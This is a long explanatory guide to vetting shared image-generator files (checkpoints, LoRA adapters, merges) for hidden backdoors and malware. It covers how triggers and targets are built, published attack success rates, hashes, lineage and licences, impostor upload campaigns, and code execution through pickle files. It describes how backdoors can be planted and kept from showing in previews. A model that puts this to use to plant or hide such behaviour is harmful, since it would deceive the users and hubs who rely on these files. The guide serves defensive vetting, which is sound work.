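# Backdoored checkpoints, LoRA adapters and merges for image generators, and how to vet them

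## What people share, and what a backdoor in a shared image model is

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The best-known generators that anyone can download and run at home belong to the Stable Diffusion family. Much hobby work uses two older members of the family, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, as base models, which are general-purpose generators that other people modify. People train a base model to produce a painter's style, a cartoon character or a particular face, then save the result as a file and publish it on a hub, a website where users upload and download models, such as Civitai, Hugging Face or the Chinese site LibLib.

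People who download these files rarely know the people who made them. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes users choosing files by preview pictures, titles and community ratings, with no practical way to inspect them before loading. A file chosen this way may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone deliberately added and that stays hidden until a certain word or phrase appears in the prompt. Until then, the file works as advertised. Vetting a file means looking for such behaviour before using or hosting it, which requires some idea of which part of the generator the file can change.

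### From a prompt to a picture

The tokenizer handles the prompt first. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (about 49,000 in Stable Diffusion 1.5), and passes on each token's ID number. It contains no network weights, but it determines what counts as the same word. A Latin "o" and a Cyrillic "о" look identical on screen but yield different tokens. One published attack uses such look-alikes to trigger its backdoor, as Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *TokenScanner*, which presents a tool that searches adapters for suspicious words.

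Next, the text encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in version 1.5. Its layers adjust each vector according to the tokens before it, so "car" gets different numbers in "cool car" than in "red car". The generator needs this sensitivity to context to distinguish a toy car from a police car, but a backdoor can exploit it too.

Image generation starts from random noise. To reduce computation, the program works on a compressed grid instead of on pixels. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the grid has 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. A denoising network (a U-Net in Stable Diffusion) estimates the noise in the grid, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. It repeats this step, typically a few dozen times, until a picture has taken shape. The network's makers trained it on pictures to which they had added known amounts of noise. A number called the seed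 determines the starting noise. The same file, prompt, settings and seed give practically the same picture each time, so a tester can change only the file and see what difference it makes.

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention, which is computed in many layers of the U-Net. Each position in the partly generated image has a query, Q = W_Q F, where F is the image's features at that stage. Each token has a key, K = W_K C, and a value, V = W_V C, where C is the text encoder's output vectors. The network compares queries with keys to weight each token for each position, then uses those weights to combine the values: softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inputs to the keys and values come directly from the text, while the queries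 depend on the evolving image. Anyone who has the file can therefore calculate how W_K and W_V transform a given word without generating an image, and several of the checks on weights rely on this.

Finally, the image decoder expands the grid into a full-sized picture. It receives no text, so a word in the prompt can affect the picture only through the text encoder and the denoising network.

Newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net in the middle of this chain with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models (Shenaj, 2026, *Personalized Diffusion Models*). Their layers also combine text and image information differently, so a check written for U-Net cross-attention needs adapting before it works on them.

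### What each kind of file changes

| File | What it holds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | All the weights of a generator, usually two gigabytes or more | Text encoder, denoising network and decoder |
| DreamBooth fine-tune | Usually a full checkpoint, sometimes an adapter | The denoising network, and in some versions the text encoder |
| LoRA adapter | Small weight changes, often 2 to 200 megabytes | Selected matrices in the denoising network, the text encoder or both |
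| Textual-inversion embedding | One or a few vectors, usually some kilobytes | No existing weight; it adds a word to the prompt vocabulary |
| Merge | A checkpoint or adapter that blends the weights of others | Anything that its ancestors changed |

DreamBooth is a training method, and hubs also use the name as a label for what it produces. It fine-tunes the network on a few pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog, until a chosen phrase produces images of that dog. Textual inversion has the same aim, but it only searches for a vector, called an embedding, that makes the unchanged network draw the dog. An embedding can therefore produce only what the generator could already draw, while a checkpoint or an adapter can add something new. A merge involves no training. Its maker averages or adds up weights that other people trained, and may not know what was in them.

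LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs a closer look because it is the format that people share most. It began as a way of adapting language models, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation. The weights of the base model stay as they were. For a chosen matrix W, training produces two thin matrices, A and B, and loading the adapter has the effect of replacing W with

W + αBA.

The saving comes from the shape of A and B. One cross-attention matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns a text vector of 768 numbers into 320 numbers, so it has 320 × 768 = 245,760 weights. At rank 8, A is 8 × 768 and B is 320 × 8, so the adapter stores 6,144 + 2,560 = 8,704 numbers for this matrix, about 3.5% of the original. In general, a rank-r update to a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs takes r(d_in + d_out) numbers. For a whole model, *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 860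 million parameters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 11 million for a harmless adapter made for it.

The α in the formula is the scale factor. Chen and colleagues explain that users typically set it between 0, where the adapter does nothing, and 1, and that each adapter's page on Civitai lists a recommended value. Training programs have a separate setting, also called alpha, which Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* describes as a number that trainers often set equal to the rank or to a multiple of it. Common software divides that number by the rank and multiplies the result by the user's setting to get the α applied to the weights.

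An adapter of just 8,704 numbers can hold a behaviour that appears for one phrase and hardly any other, because a low-rank change can be selective. If z is the vector of some token, the adapter changes the layer's output by αBAz. Multiplying z by A reduces its 768 numbers to eight, one for each direction to which this adapter responds. If z has no component in any of those directions, the adapter leaves the output unchanged. Qiu and colleagues give the exact squared size of the change, with α left out, as the sum over j of σ_j²(v_j·z)², where the v_j are the directions and the σ_j their strengths. An adapter can thus leave most words nearly alone and respond strongly to a few. An uploader can use this honestly to tie a painter's style to a keyword, or dishonestly to tie something else to another word, and the formula is the same in both cases.

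### How many files there are

The published figures count different things, and the largest counts adapters trained rather than published. Runpod, a company that rents graphics processors to Civitai, quotes an unnamed Civitai engineer as saying that 868,069 LoRA adapters were trained on its machines in one month. That month was June 2025 at the latest, because an earlier version of Runpod's case study was online by then. In its review of 2024, Civitai reported removing about 4,500 models, or 1.4% of those published that year. That implies roughly 320,000 models were published in all of 2024, well under half the number of adapters trained in Runpod's single month, so most trained adapters presumably never leave their creators' accounts.

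The other much-cited figure comes from *Beyond LoRA*, a Hugging Face blog post from June 2026. In a sample of 10,000 image-generation files, 7,111 (71%) were LoRA adapters. Liu and Zhang rightly cite this as evidence of LoRA's popularity, but the sample came from an external site that the post doesn't name, not from Hugging Face's own hub. The post also reports that 98.4% of the 20,834 model pages on the hub that mention exactly one lightweight fine-tuning technique mention LoRA, but these pages cover models of every kind, not just image generators.

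The 2026 KDnuggets article *Best Free Image Generators on Hugging Face Right Now* mentions some 90,000 image-generation options on Hugging Face. Chen and colleagues counted 261 new adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on LibLib between July and August 2025. The most popular adapters have hundreds of thousands of downloads, and some have millions. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of all model downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

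None of these figures measures how many files carry a backdoor. Lyu, Chen, Liu and their colleagues made the backdoored adapters for their experiments, so their results show that such adapters are possible but not how common they are.

### Trigger, target and the two rates

Lyu and colleagues give a harmless example. Suppose somebody uploads an adapter for drawing sports cars. A prompt containing "car" produces a sports car, but a prompt containing "cool car" produces a cat. The phrase "cool car" is the trigger, the cat is the target, and the backdoor is the hidden link between them. A real attacker would choose a different target, and Lyu and colleagues mention commercial advertising, political propaganda and extremist material.

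Hubs use "trigger word" for the keyword an uploader gives for calling up an adapter's style or subject, which is easily confused with a backdoor's trigger. "Activation word" is a better name, since the keyword isn't secret. In the example, the activation word is "car", and the trigger contains it. This is partly why the backdoor is hard to notice, because the user has every reason to type "car" and might well put "cool" in front of it.

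Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of images that show the target when the trigger is in the prompt. If 490 out of 500 "cool car" pictures show a cat, the rate is 98%. The accidental activation rate is the share that show the target when the trigger is absent. If 5 out of 500 plain "car" pictures show a cat, the rate is 1%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate so that the backdoor works reliably, and an accidental activation rate close to zero because a stray cat in the preview pictures would reveal the backdoor.

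Published attacks come close to both aims. Lyu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the main tests by Chen and colleagues, the accidental activation rate was 0 to 4% on plain prompts and at most 6% when the prompt included the activation word. These accidental activation rates exclude the rate at which the original, harmless adapter draws the target anyway. If 2 of 500 "car" pictures from a clean adapter contained a cat, for example, the 1% above would become 0.6%.

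The baseline matters for the attack success rate too. One backdoor in that study made the word "sportswear" produce a particular brand's logo, but harmless adapters given the same word also drew the logo in 4% of images. A famous logo in a few images out of a hundred is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

Both rates also depend on the exact prompt. Chen and colleagues built an adapter that put a phishing link into pictures when the prompt contained a common word, the trigger. The attack succeeded 97.8% of the time when the prompt also included the activation word for the adapter's advertised style, but 10.8% of the time with the trigger alone. Someone who tested the trigger without the activation word would have seen a clean picture about nine times in ten.

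Papers also differ in how they decide whether a picture shows the target, so I would not read much into a gap of a few points between two papers' success rates. Lyu's team left the decision to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen's team used OpenAI's GPT-4o and had people re-examine the images it rejected. When Chen's team compared automatic judging with human labels, the automatic judging missed about 14% of the sexual images but only 1% of the bloody ones.

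### Four problems that are easy to confuse

A shared file with no backdoor can still produce unwanted pictures, and a file can also do damage without producing any picture. It helps to distinguish four cases, because they harm different people and need different checks.

Whom a backdoor harms depends on who knows the trigger. If the trigger is an everyday word, ordinary users set it off by accident, get a logo or phishing link in an unrelated picture, and may pass the picture on. If the trigger is a secret string, a user of the adapter may never see the target content, and the backdoor harms the hub instead. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who hides explicit or bloody content in a popular adapter and sells the secret string to customers, who then generate forbidden images on the hub's own service. People who merge the adapter into their own work can distribute the backdoor without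 knowing it.

A model openly made for explicit images differs from a backdoored one. Its description, tags and previews disclose what it draws, so the person who loads it gets what they wanted, and there is no hidden behavior to detect. Any harm falls mainly on outsiders, especially real people whose likeness someone uses without consent. Qiu and colleagues cite a study of 221,304 files on Civitai that flagged 33,804 (15.27%) as targeting real individuals, though that category is not limited to explicit files.

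Their own paper deals with an in-between case, in which an uploader trains an adapter on explicit or otherwise problematic material and doesn't disclose this on its page. The uploader deceives the hub, much as someone uploading a backdoor does. But the undisclosed subject is the main thing the adapter learned, so a search for what it mainly draws has a fair chance of finding it. A backdoor exists alongside a genuine advertised function, and the same search may well return that function instead.

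Drift can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A checkpoint trained on many nudes, or a merge descended from one, may produce nudity from prompts that don't ask for it. Fine-tuning routinely changes things its maker didn't intend to change, which Qiu and colleagues call collateral concepts. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) treats toxic output and backdoor attacks as separate problems, and the two do look different in testing. Drift appears across a wide range of prompts at a moderate rate, and no single phrase triggers it. It harms users who wanted a portrait they could show a client, developers who built a public app on the model in good faith, and the app's audience, which may include children. However, intent is harder to establish than behaviour, and a backdoor triggered by a very common word could pass for drift.

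Malware is program code that runs when somebody opens the file. It can steal passwords or take over the computer before the user has typed a prompt, and the victim is whoever owns the machine. The pictures may be ordinary. A virus scan cannot detect the other three problems, because a backdoor of the "cool car" kind consists of weights, with no code for a scanner to find.

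## Tracing a file's origin and reading its licence

The easiest check is to read the file's record on the hub before downloading it, which needs no special software. The record lists who uploaded the file and when, its base model, its download count and its licence. The uploader enters much of this information, but if it is accurate, it identifies the harmless original to compare the file with later.

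### What an uploader can invent

| Record | Who supplies it | Can the uploader make it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Account name, description, preview pictures | Uploader | Yes |
| Upload and update dates | Hub | No |
| Downloads and likes | Hub | No, but fake accounts and scripts can inflate them |
| Version name, base model, parents, licence | Uploader | Yes |
| Notes in the file header | Training program | Yes, by editing them |
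| Hash | Anyone who has the file can compute it | No |

An account that has published for years, with files that other people have used and discussed, has more to lose by uploading a backdoored file than one created last week. A long history is still weak evidence, because accounts change hands. If the account bears the name of a company or a known artist, a better test is whether their own website links to it, since an impostor can copy a logo and a description but can't edit somebody else's website. A creation date of 2 March 2022 on Hugging Face may be later than the true one, because the site began recording creation dates that day and gave that date to everything older (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*).

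A file's stated base model is a claim made by the uploader. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders enter the base model, training datasets and licence in a block of text at the top of the model's description page, called a model card, although many upload tools fill in some of this automatically. The card is optional, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, and Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined.

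The file itself provides a partial cross-check. Many image-model files use the safetensors format, which starts with a header listing the name and shape of every matrix. An uploader can't choose the shapes freely, because the generator can't load an adapter whose matrices don't fit. The cross-attention matrices that process the prompt take 768 inputs in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2,048 in SDXL, so anyone can tell which of the two an adapter is for. Shapes can't distinguish between two fine-tunes of the same base model, though, which is often what the person vetting the file wants to do.

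The header also has room for free text, where popular training programs record the name of the base model, the training date and how often each word appeared in the picture captions. Civitai's *ModelParseMetadata* describes a tool for extracting the header. Caption words that don't fit the adapter's stated purpose are suspicious, such as a sportswear brand in an adapter for watercolour landscapes. But anyone can rewrite or delete this text without changing the weights, so a header with nothing suspicious in it proves little.

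### What a hash establishes

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the bytes of a file. The usual kind, SHA-256, has 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing a single weight produces an unrelated value. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256, so if the hash of a download matches the published hash, the download is identical to the file that was originally hashed.

Civitai's *Model versions* documents six kinds of hash for each file and a public way to look files up by hash. Someone with an unlabelled file can submit its hash and get back the version it belongs to, with its name, stated base model and dates. Each request can cover up to 100 files, or 10,000 if the user needs only the version numbers. Hugging Face had no public way to search by SHA-256 in June 2025, according to a forum reply by Triskel Data Deterministic AI in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*.

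Some hashes are weaker than others. CRC32, one of the six, detects accidental damage, but someone tampering with a file can easily keep it unchanged. The "AutoV2" hash in Civitai's example is only the first ten hexadecimal digits of the SHA-256. That allows about 1.1 trillion values, few enough for somebody with graphics processors to search for a match. An eight-digit hash from early Stable Diffusion software covers only 64 kilobytes of the file, starting one megabyte in, so a checkpoint altered anywhere else keeps the same hash. Confusing the old and new formats also causes false alarms. In *My model hash is different from others with the identical model*, forum user tintinbananas worried that a download was the wrong one until somebody explained that 0873291ac5 and a87fd7da were two hashes of the same file. Comparing all 64 digits of the SHA-256 avoids both problems.

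A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but it doesn't show how they behave. If the version on Civitai has a backdoor, a downloaded copy with the same hash has it too. Somebody must first examine the file by other means, and then everyone else can use the hash to check that they have the same file.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. Saving the same weights with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changes the hash but hardly changes the pictures. Editing a note in the header also changes the SHA-256, although some LoRA software computes a separate hash that skips the header and stays the same. An empty lookup result is ambiguous too, because Civitai returns "not found" both for files it has never seen and for files whose version is no longer published. Someone who has only the file may therefore be unable to tell that a hub has withdrawn that version.

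Recording a file's hash when vetting it also protects against later changes. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) describes an uploader who first published language-model files with a Windows trojan attached to the end. A later update changed the template that wraps each user's prompt, so that the model printed the command for unpacking the trojan. Anyone who had tested the original and then downloaded the latest version got something they hadn't tested. The paper's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Those numbers are small, but it takes almost no effort to record the exact version and SHA-256, and to download that version again rather than "latest".

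### Declared parents and missing recipes

Hugging Face's pages display a model tree, which links a file to the models it came from and to those made from it. The tree relies on a single field in the model card, where the uploader enters one parent for a fine-tune or an adapter and a list of parents for a merge. Hugging Face infers the type of relationship unless the uploader states it. Because uploaders supply the parents themselves, they can falsely list a well-regarded model or leave out one with a bad reputation.

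Even an accurate entry is incomplete. It gives the parent's repository but no version or hash, so the parent may have changed since. For a merge, it lists the parents but not their proportions.

Civitai records less about which models a file was made from. Civitai's *Models* shows that users can filter checkpoints by whether they are trained or merged, and every version has a base-model label such as "SDXL 1.0" or "Illustrious". The version record in the site's documentation has no field for parent models. Users can also filter for models trained on Civitai's own service. This is useful because Civitai knows first-hand where those models were trained, but the filter doesn't show what pictures the uploader supplied.

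For a merge, the missing piece is the recipe: the parents' hashes, the proportions and the method of combining them. Suppose a merge M consists of 60% of checkpoint A and 40% of checkpoint B, so that every weight in it is

M = 0.6A + 0.4B.

With the recipe, anyone can download A and B, check their hashes, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the upload. Differences larger than rounding errors mean the uploader did something else as well. The extra step may have been innocent, such as adding a lighting adapter at the end, but it needs an explanation. If one parent has disappeared from the hub, anyone with the recipe can still reconstruct it from the other parent and the merge M. For example, B = (M − 0.6A)/0.4, apart from rounding.

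Without the recipe, nobody can calculate a merge's parents from its weights alone. A weight of 0.32 could come from 0.20 and 0.50, from 0.10 and 0.65, or from many other pairs and proportions. Someone who suspects a particular parent can still test for it. But if a researcher later finds a backdoor in one of the parents, the hub has no list of the merges made from it.

### How impostors attract downloads

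Most people skip these checks and judge a file by its popularity, so impostors make their files look popular. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts in a campaign that began in September 2026, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known Chinese language model. The most popular one had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. It contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, and Hugging Face's automatic scans missed it.

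Removing the accounts didn't end the campaign. Antipov describes 19 new repositories within days, and when the report appeared on 31 October, a copy of the most popular fake was still available under another account. Pluto's researchers reasonably warn that the number of downloads isn't the number of infected machines, since automated systems also download models.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that impersonated an OpenAI release in May 2026. It copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter almost word for word, added instructions to run a malicious program, and reached first place on the hub's trending list. It collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that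 liked it, 657 had names built on one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Some of the same accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same malicious code on a single day in April. Checking an account's followers and other uploads can therefore turn up evidence, although here the connection emerged only after somebody had recognised the malware.

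Neither campaign involved an image generator, and both delivered malware instead of a backdoor in the weights. They are still good evidence of how easily a stranger can get a familiar name and a large download count.

Chen and colleagues propose a different way to get people to download a backdoored image adapter. The attacker picks a paid adapter near the top of a hub's rankings and releases a backdoored "free version". The original is already well known, so the copy needs little promotion. The copy also produces the images people expect, so previews and positive comments don't help detect the backdoor. Checks for plain re-uploads may miss it too, because the backdoor changes the weights and therefore the file's hash.

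If the hub publishes the SHA-256 hash of the paid original, a user can compare it with the hash of the free copy without buying anything. A mismatch proves that the files differ, but not that the copy has a backdoor. Somebody who gives away another person's paid work is probably breaking its terms, which is reason enough to look elsewhere.

### Signing and bills of materials

A digital signature would make some impersonation harder. The maker of a file computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key approved exactly these bytes. If a famous maker signs every release, a file that a stranger passes off as theirs will lack a valid signature. However, an attacker can still produce a valid signature for a backdoored file with their own key. Users also need a trustworthy way to learn which key belongs to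 whom.

Verma and Patel write in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that makers rarely sign models, that hubs and users rarely enforce checksums, and that existing signatures don't always cover the weights. They work for the security vendor Trend Micro, and their article promotes its product, but Civitai's documentation is consistent with their account. The version record it describes has six hashes and no signature.

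Unlike a signature, a bill of materials lists what went into a model, including its datasets, parent models, software and licences. The SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX standards both have formats for AI models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, found that these formats could represent the whole chain from dataset to application, but that nothing fills them in automatically. Someone vetting an image adapter today is unlikely to find a bill of materials for it. Even if there is one, an uploader who wanted to hide a parent model could leave it out of both the bill and the model card.

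### What the licences allow

Licences can also help trace a file's lineage, because many of them require people to pass terms on. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL have licences from the OpenRAIL family (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License). These licences let anyone use, change, share and sell the model, except for forbidden uses such as breaking the law, harassment, spreading false information to harm somebody, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* reproduces the text of the CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License of November 2022, the type that SDXL uses.

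Someone who publishes a fine-tune or merge of such a model may license it under different terms, but must keep at least the same use restrictions, include a copy of the original licence and mark the files they changed. The licensor claims no rights in the pictures users generate. *FAQ about License*, a page about the anime model Animagine XL 3.1, quotes the clause that makes users responsible for those pictures.

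Newer base models have stricter commercial terms. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024 under a licence that allowed free commercial use only by people and companies with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Stability has since revised its terms. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, captured a version dated 12 May 2026 that permits fine-tunes and LoRA adapters. Because the terms can change, anyone relying on the licence should save a dated copy with the file.

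Black Forest Labs released its FLUX.1-dev model under a non-commercial licence and the faster FLUX.1-schnell under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. The non-commercial licence affects many files, because FLUX.1-dev had more declared descendants than any other model in Laufer and colleagues' data. A fine-tune of FLUX.1-dev labelled Apache 2.0 is suspicious, because its uploader had no right to drop the non-commercial condition.

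Civitai lets uploaders set their own permissions on top of the base model's licence. These cover whether others must credit the uploader and whether they may share merges, give those merges different permissions, sell generated images, sell the model, or offer it on paid generation services. Civitai's documentation uses a checkpoint called WAI-illustrious-SDXL as an example. Its permissions let others sell images, share merges, choose different permissions for those merges and omit the credit. They also let Civitai offer the model on its own service.

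Those last permissions matter for tracing because they let anyone merge the checkpoint, which had 1,272,529 downloads in the example, without naming it. Generous terms, which most users would welcome, can therefore leave a merge with no record of that source.

### A merge with conflicting parents

Suppose somebody wants to publish a merge of Animagine XL 3.1 and another SDXL checkpoint. Animagine XL 3.1 uses the Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD. According to *FAQ about License*, anyone who merges this model must make the result available to everyone, so the merge can't be exclusive to one generation site.

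The second checkpoint has terms like those written by one Civitai user and reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB. They let people run the model on their own hardware and sell the pictures, but forbid merging and redistribution. Their definition of a derivative model covers merges, further training and any other transfer of the learned weights into a new file.

SDXL's own licence causes no difficulty here, because the Fair AI licence's list of prohibited uses is designed to be compatible with Stable Diffusion's licence, as ScanCode LicenseDB's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* shows. The conflict is between the terms of the two parent checkpoints. Publishing the merge meets Animagine's condition but violates the other checkpoint's terms. Keeping it private doesn't help, because those terms forbid making the merge at all, and neither does putting a different licence label on the new file. The maker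 needs to get permission from the second checkpoint's author or use a different checkpoint.

In practice, the maker can choose an OpenRAIL label, name only Animagine as a parent and publish. A downloader would see a familiar licence and a reputable parent, and would have no reason to suspect that half the weights came from elsewhere. Jewitt and colleagues found no tool that automatically audits licences along such a chain.

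### How often licences change on the way

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counted 188,976 models without licence information and 128,157 with it, so about 60% had none. The paper used a classifier to predict the missing licences, which raised the number of parent–child pairs available for study from 64,669 to 141,669. A predicted licence may help researchers map model families, but it doesn't give users any legal permission.

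When the licences of a parent model and its child are both known, they usually match. Laufer and colleagues found a different licence on the child in 14.98% of 320,065 parent–child pairs on Hugging Face. When they arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, 84% of the changes moved from an earlier licence to a later one. The two main licences of the Stable Diffusion family came fourth and fifth, so files descended from OpenRAIL models tended to get looser terms when their licence changed.

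Some of those changes are lawful, since OpenRAIL allows new terms that keep the use restrictions, but a plain Apache or MIT label does not include those restrictions. The pairs also cover all kinds of models and include only parents that uploaders declared. Nobody has published a comparable rate for image adapters alone, and it is impossible to calculate one for merges with undeclared parents.

Licence terms are lost much more often when a model becomes part of an application. Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to a program on GitHub. Permissive licences were kept through the whole chain in 95.1% of cases, while every category with real obligations was kept in fewer than 7%. Licences written for machine learning, the category that includes OpenRAIL, were kept in the last step, from model to application, in 4.2% of cases. The sample consists of popular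 models whose makers declared their training data, which only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do, so it may be unrepresentative in either direction. But I doubt that sampling alone explains a gap between 95% and 7%.

Jewitt and colleagues suspect that developers who can't meet an inherited licence condition either choose a permissive label or leave the licence out. The licence label is therefore poor evidence of a file's ancestry. A label that contradicts the stated base model is more informative, because at least one of the two entries must be wrong.

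### What a licence can do about a backdoor

A licence doesn't help detect a backdoor, but once somebody has found one by other means, the licence may give a hub grounds for removing the file and a wronged party grounds for a claim, depending on its wording. A backdoor that inserts phishing links probably falls under OpenRAIL's ban on unlawful use. One that adds a soft-drink logo to every picnic image may break none of the listed restrictions, and OpenRAIL doesn't require uploaders to disclose everything they trained a model to draw.

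To bring a claim, a victim must also identify the uploader. Uploaders commonly use pseudonyms, and the Qwen2 impostor was back within days under new accounts. Even if the victim succeeds, work under the OpenRAIL, MIT and Apache licences comes "as is", without any warranty. That may not protect an uploader who deliberately deceived users, but it makes an ordinary complaint about a bad file harder. Moreover, the person whose terms the uploader violated is often the maker of a parent model, not the person who got the unwanted picture.

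Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders to add contracts or restricted access rather than rely on labels alone. Requiring users to identify themselves before downloading a model could help its owner pursue someone who republishes it, but would do little for a user who has downloaded a backdoored adapter from a stranger.

Licences and hub rules could at least make tracing compulsory. Verma and Patel want hubs to require lineage information, enforce signatures and keep a permanent log of every upload, change and deletion. Attackers will lie about their files' parents, but honest users who unknowingly merge an infected adapter have no reason to hide where it came from. If they had to name each parent by its hash, a hub that found one bad file could list its declared descendants within minutes and warn everyone who had downloaded them.

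Restrictive licences discourage people from declaring a merge's parents. The maker of the Animagine merge above has a strong reason to leave out the second parent, since naming it would amount to admitting a breach. A hub that wants accurate records of each model's parents may have to let people declare a parent whose licence they have breached without immediately losing their upload, which the parent's author would understandably resent.

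## Checking that the file cannot run code

A file with a plausible record can still run malicious code on the computer that opens it. This check has to come before examining the weights or generating test images, since both involve loading the file. The risk depends largely on the file's format, because only some formats can hold executable code.

### What happens when a pickle file loads

Most older checkpoints, adapters and embeddings have names ending in .ckpt, .pt, .pth or .bin. PyTorch, the Python library that most image generators run on, saves weights by default with pickle, Python's general tool for turning objects in memory into a file. Promptfoo, which makes software that scans models, lists files with any of these four endings as possible pickles, though a .bin file may hold something else. Even an embedding of a few kilobytes can be a pickle.

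Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most instructions only put a number or a piece of text in place. But an import instruction fetches a named function from the Python software on the computer, and a call instruction runs that function on data from the file. Harmless checkpoints need both to call the PyTorch function that rebuilds a matrix, but pickle itself doesn't limit which functions a file may call.

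A pickle can run any Python code, even though it can only name functions that already exist on the computer. It can name one of Python's built-in functions that run text as a program, and supply the text itself. That program has the same access to the computer as the person who loaded the file, and it runs before the model produces anything, as the security firm 8kSec points out.

In Hugging Face's demonstration, a doctored file prints a message and then returns the original data intact. A malicious checkpoint can likewise run code and still load as a normal image generator, so good pictures are not evidence that it ran no malicious code.

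### What safetensors stores instead

A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. Besides the names, shapes and notes already described, the header gives each matrix's number format and where its numbers start and end. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

Take the rank-8 adapter from the earlier example, whose matrices A and B hold 6,144 and 2,560 numbers. At two bytes per number, A takes 12,288 bytes and B takes 5,120. The header lists A as 8 × 768 at positions 0 to 12,288, and B as 320 × 8 at positions 12,288 to 17,408. Loading then takes four steps:

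1. The loader reads the header's length, then the header.
2. It checks that the shapes match the positions.
3. It copies each range of bytes into an array of the right shape.
4. The image program finds each array by name and adds it to the right layer.

The code that draws pictures is already on the user's computer, and the file supplies only numbers for it. No step runs a function named in the file. A command written in the file's notes remains text, and a program placed among the weights is read as a matrix of unusual numbers.

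Düzgün notes that the loader also rejects a file with bytes that belong to no matrix, so nobody can simply attach a program to the end. *EvilModel*, a 2021 paper Düzgün also mentions, hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. Safetensors doesn't prevent this, but the hidden bytes do nothing unless another program extracts and runs them.

Renaming a .ckpt file to .safetensors doesn't convert it. A safetensors loader would read the first eight bytes of the pickle as an impossibly large header length and stop with an error. The loader could also have bugs, which is a reason to keep it up to date.

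### What the hubs' scans report

Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV each time somebody changes a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, it scans every file, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) cites the documentation for a limit to files under 2 GB. If that limit applies, it excludes most full checkpoints but hardly any adapters. Either way, ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, according to *Pickle Scanning*.

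Hugging Face runs a second scan on pickle files, which reads their instructions without running them. The site lists each file's imports beside it and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that this scan isn't foolproof and leaves users to decide whether a file is safe.

Two outside companies also scan files on the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI, the company's Guardian tool catches attacks in pickle and several other formats. When JFrog's scanner finds code in a file, it also analyses what the code would do. This is meant to reduce false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, because code inside model weights isn't always malicious.

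Civitai publishes two results for each file, one from a pickle scan and one from a virus scan. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents a job that runs the virus scanner ClamAV on a model file. Pub.dev's *CivitaFile class*, which documents a third-party program for reading Civitai's records, lists the possible results.

| Label | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: "ok" | The antivirus found no known malware | Pickle attacks and new malware |
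| Hugging Face: "infected" | The antivirus matched something in the file | Whether it is a false alarm |
| Hugging Face: neither badge | The scan is waiting, running or has failed | Everything |
| Hugging Face: highlighted import | The pickle imports a function that looks suspicious | What the function does in this file |
| Hugging Face: warning on the repository | A scan rated at least one file unsafe | Whether the file is malicious |
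| Civitai: "Success" | The scan finished and raised no alarm | Anything that this scan can't detect |
| Civitai: "Danger" | The scan raised an alarm | Whether it is a false alarm |
| Civitai: "Pending" or "Error" | There is no result yet, or the scan failed | Everything |

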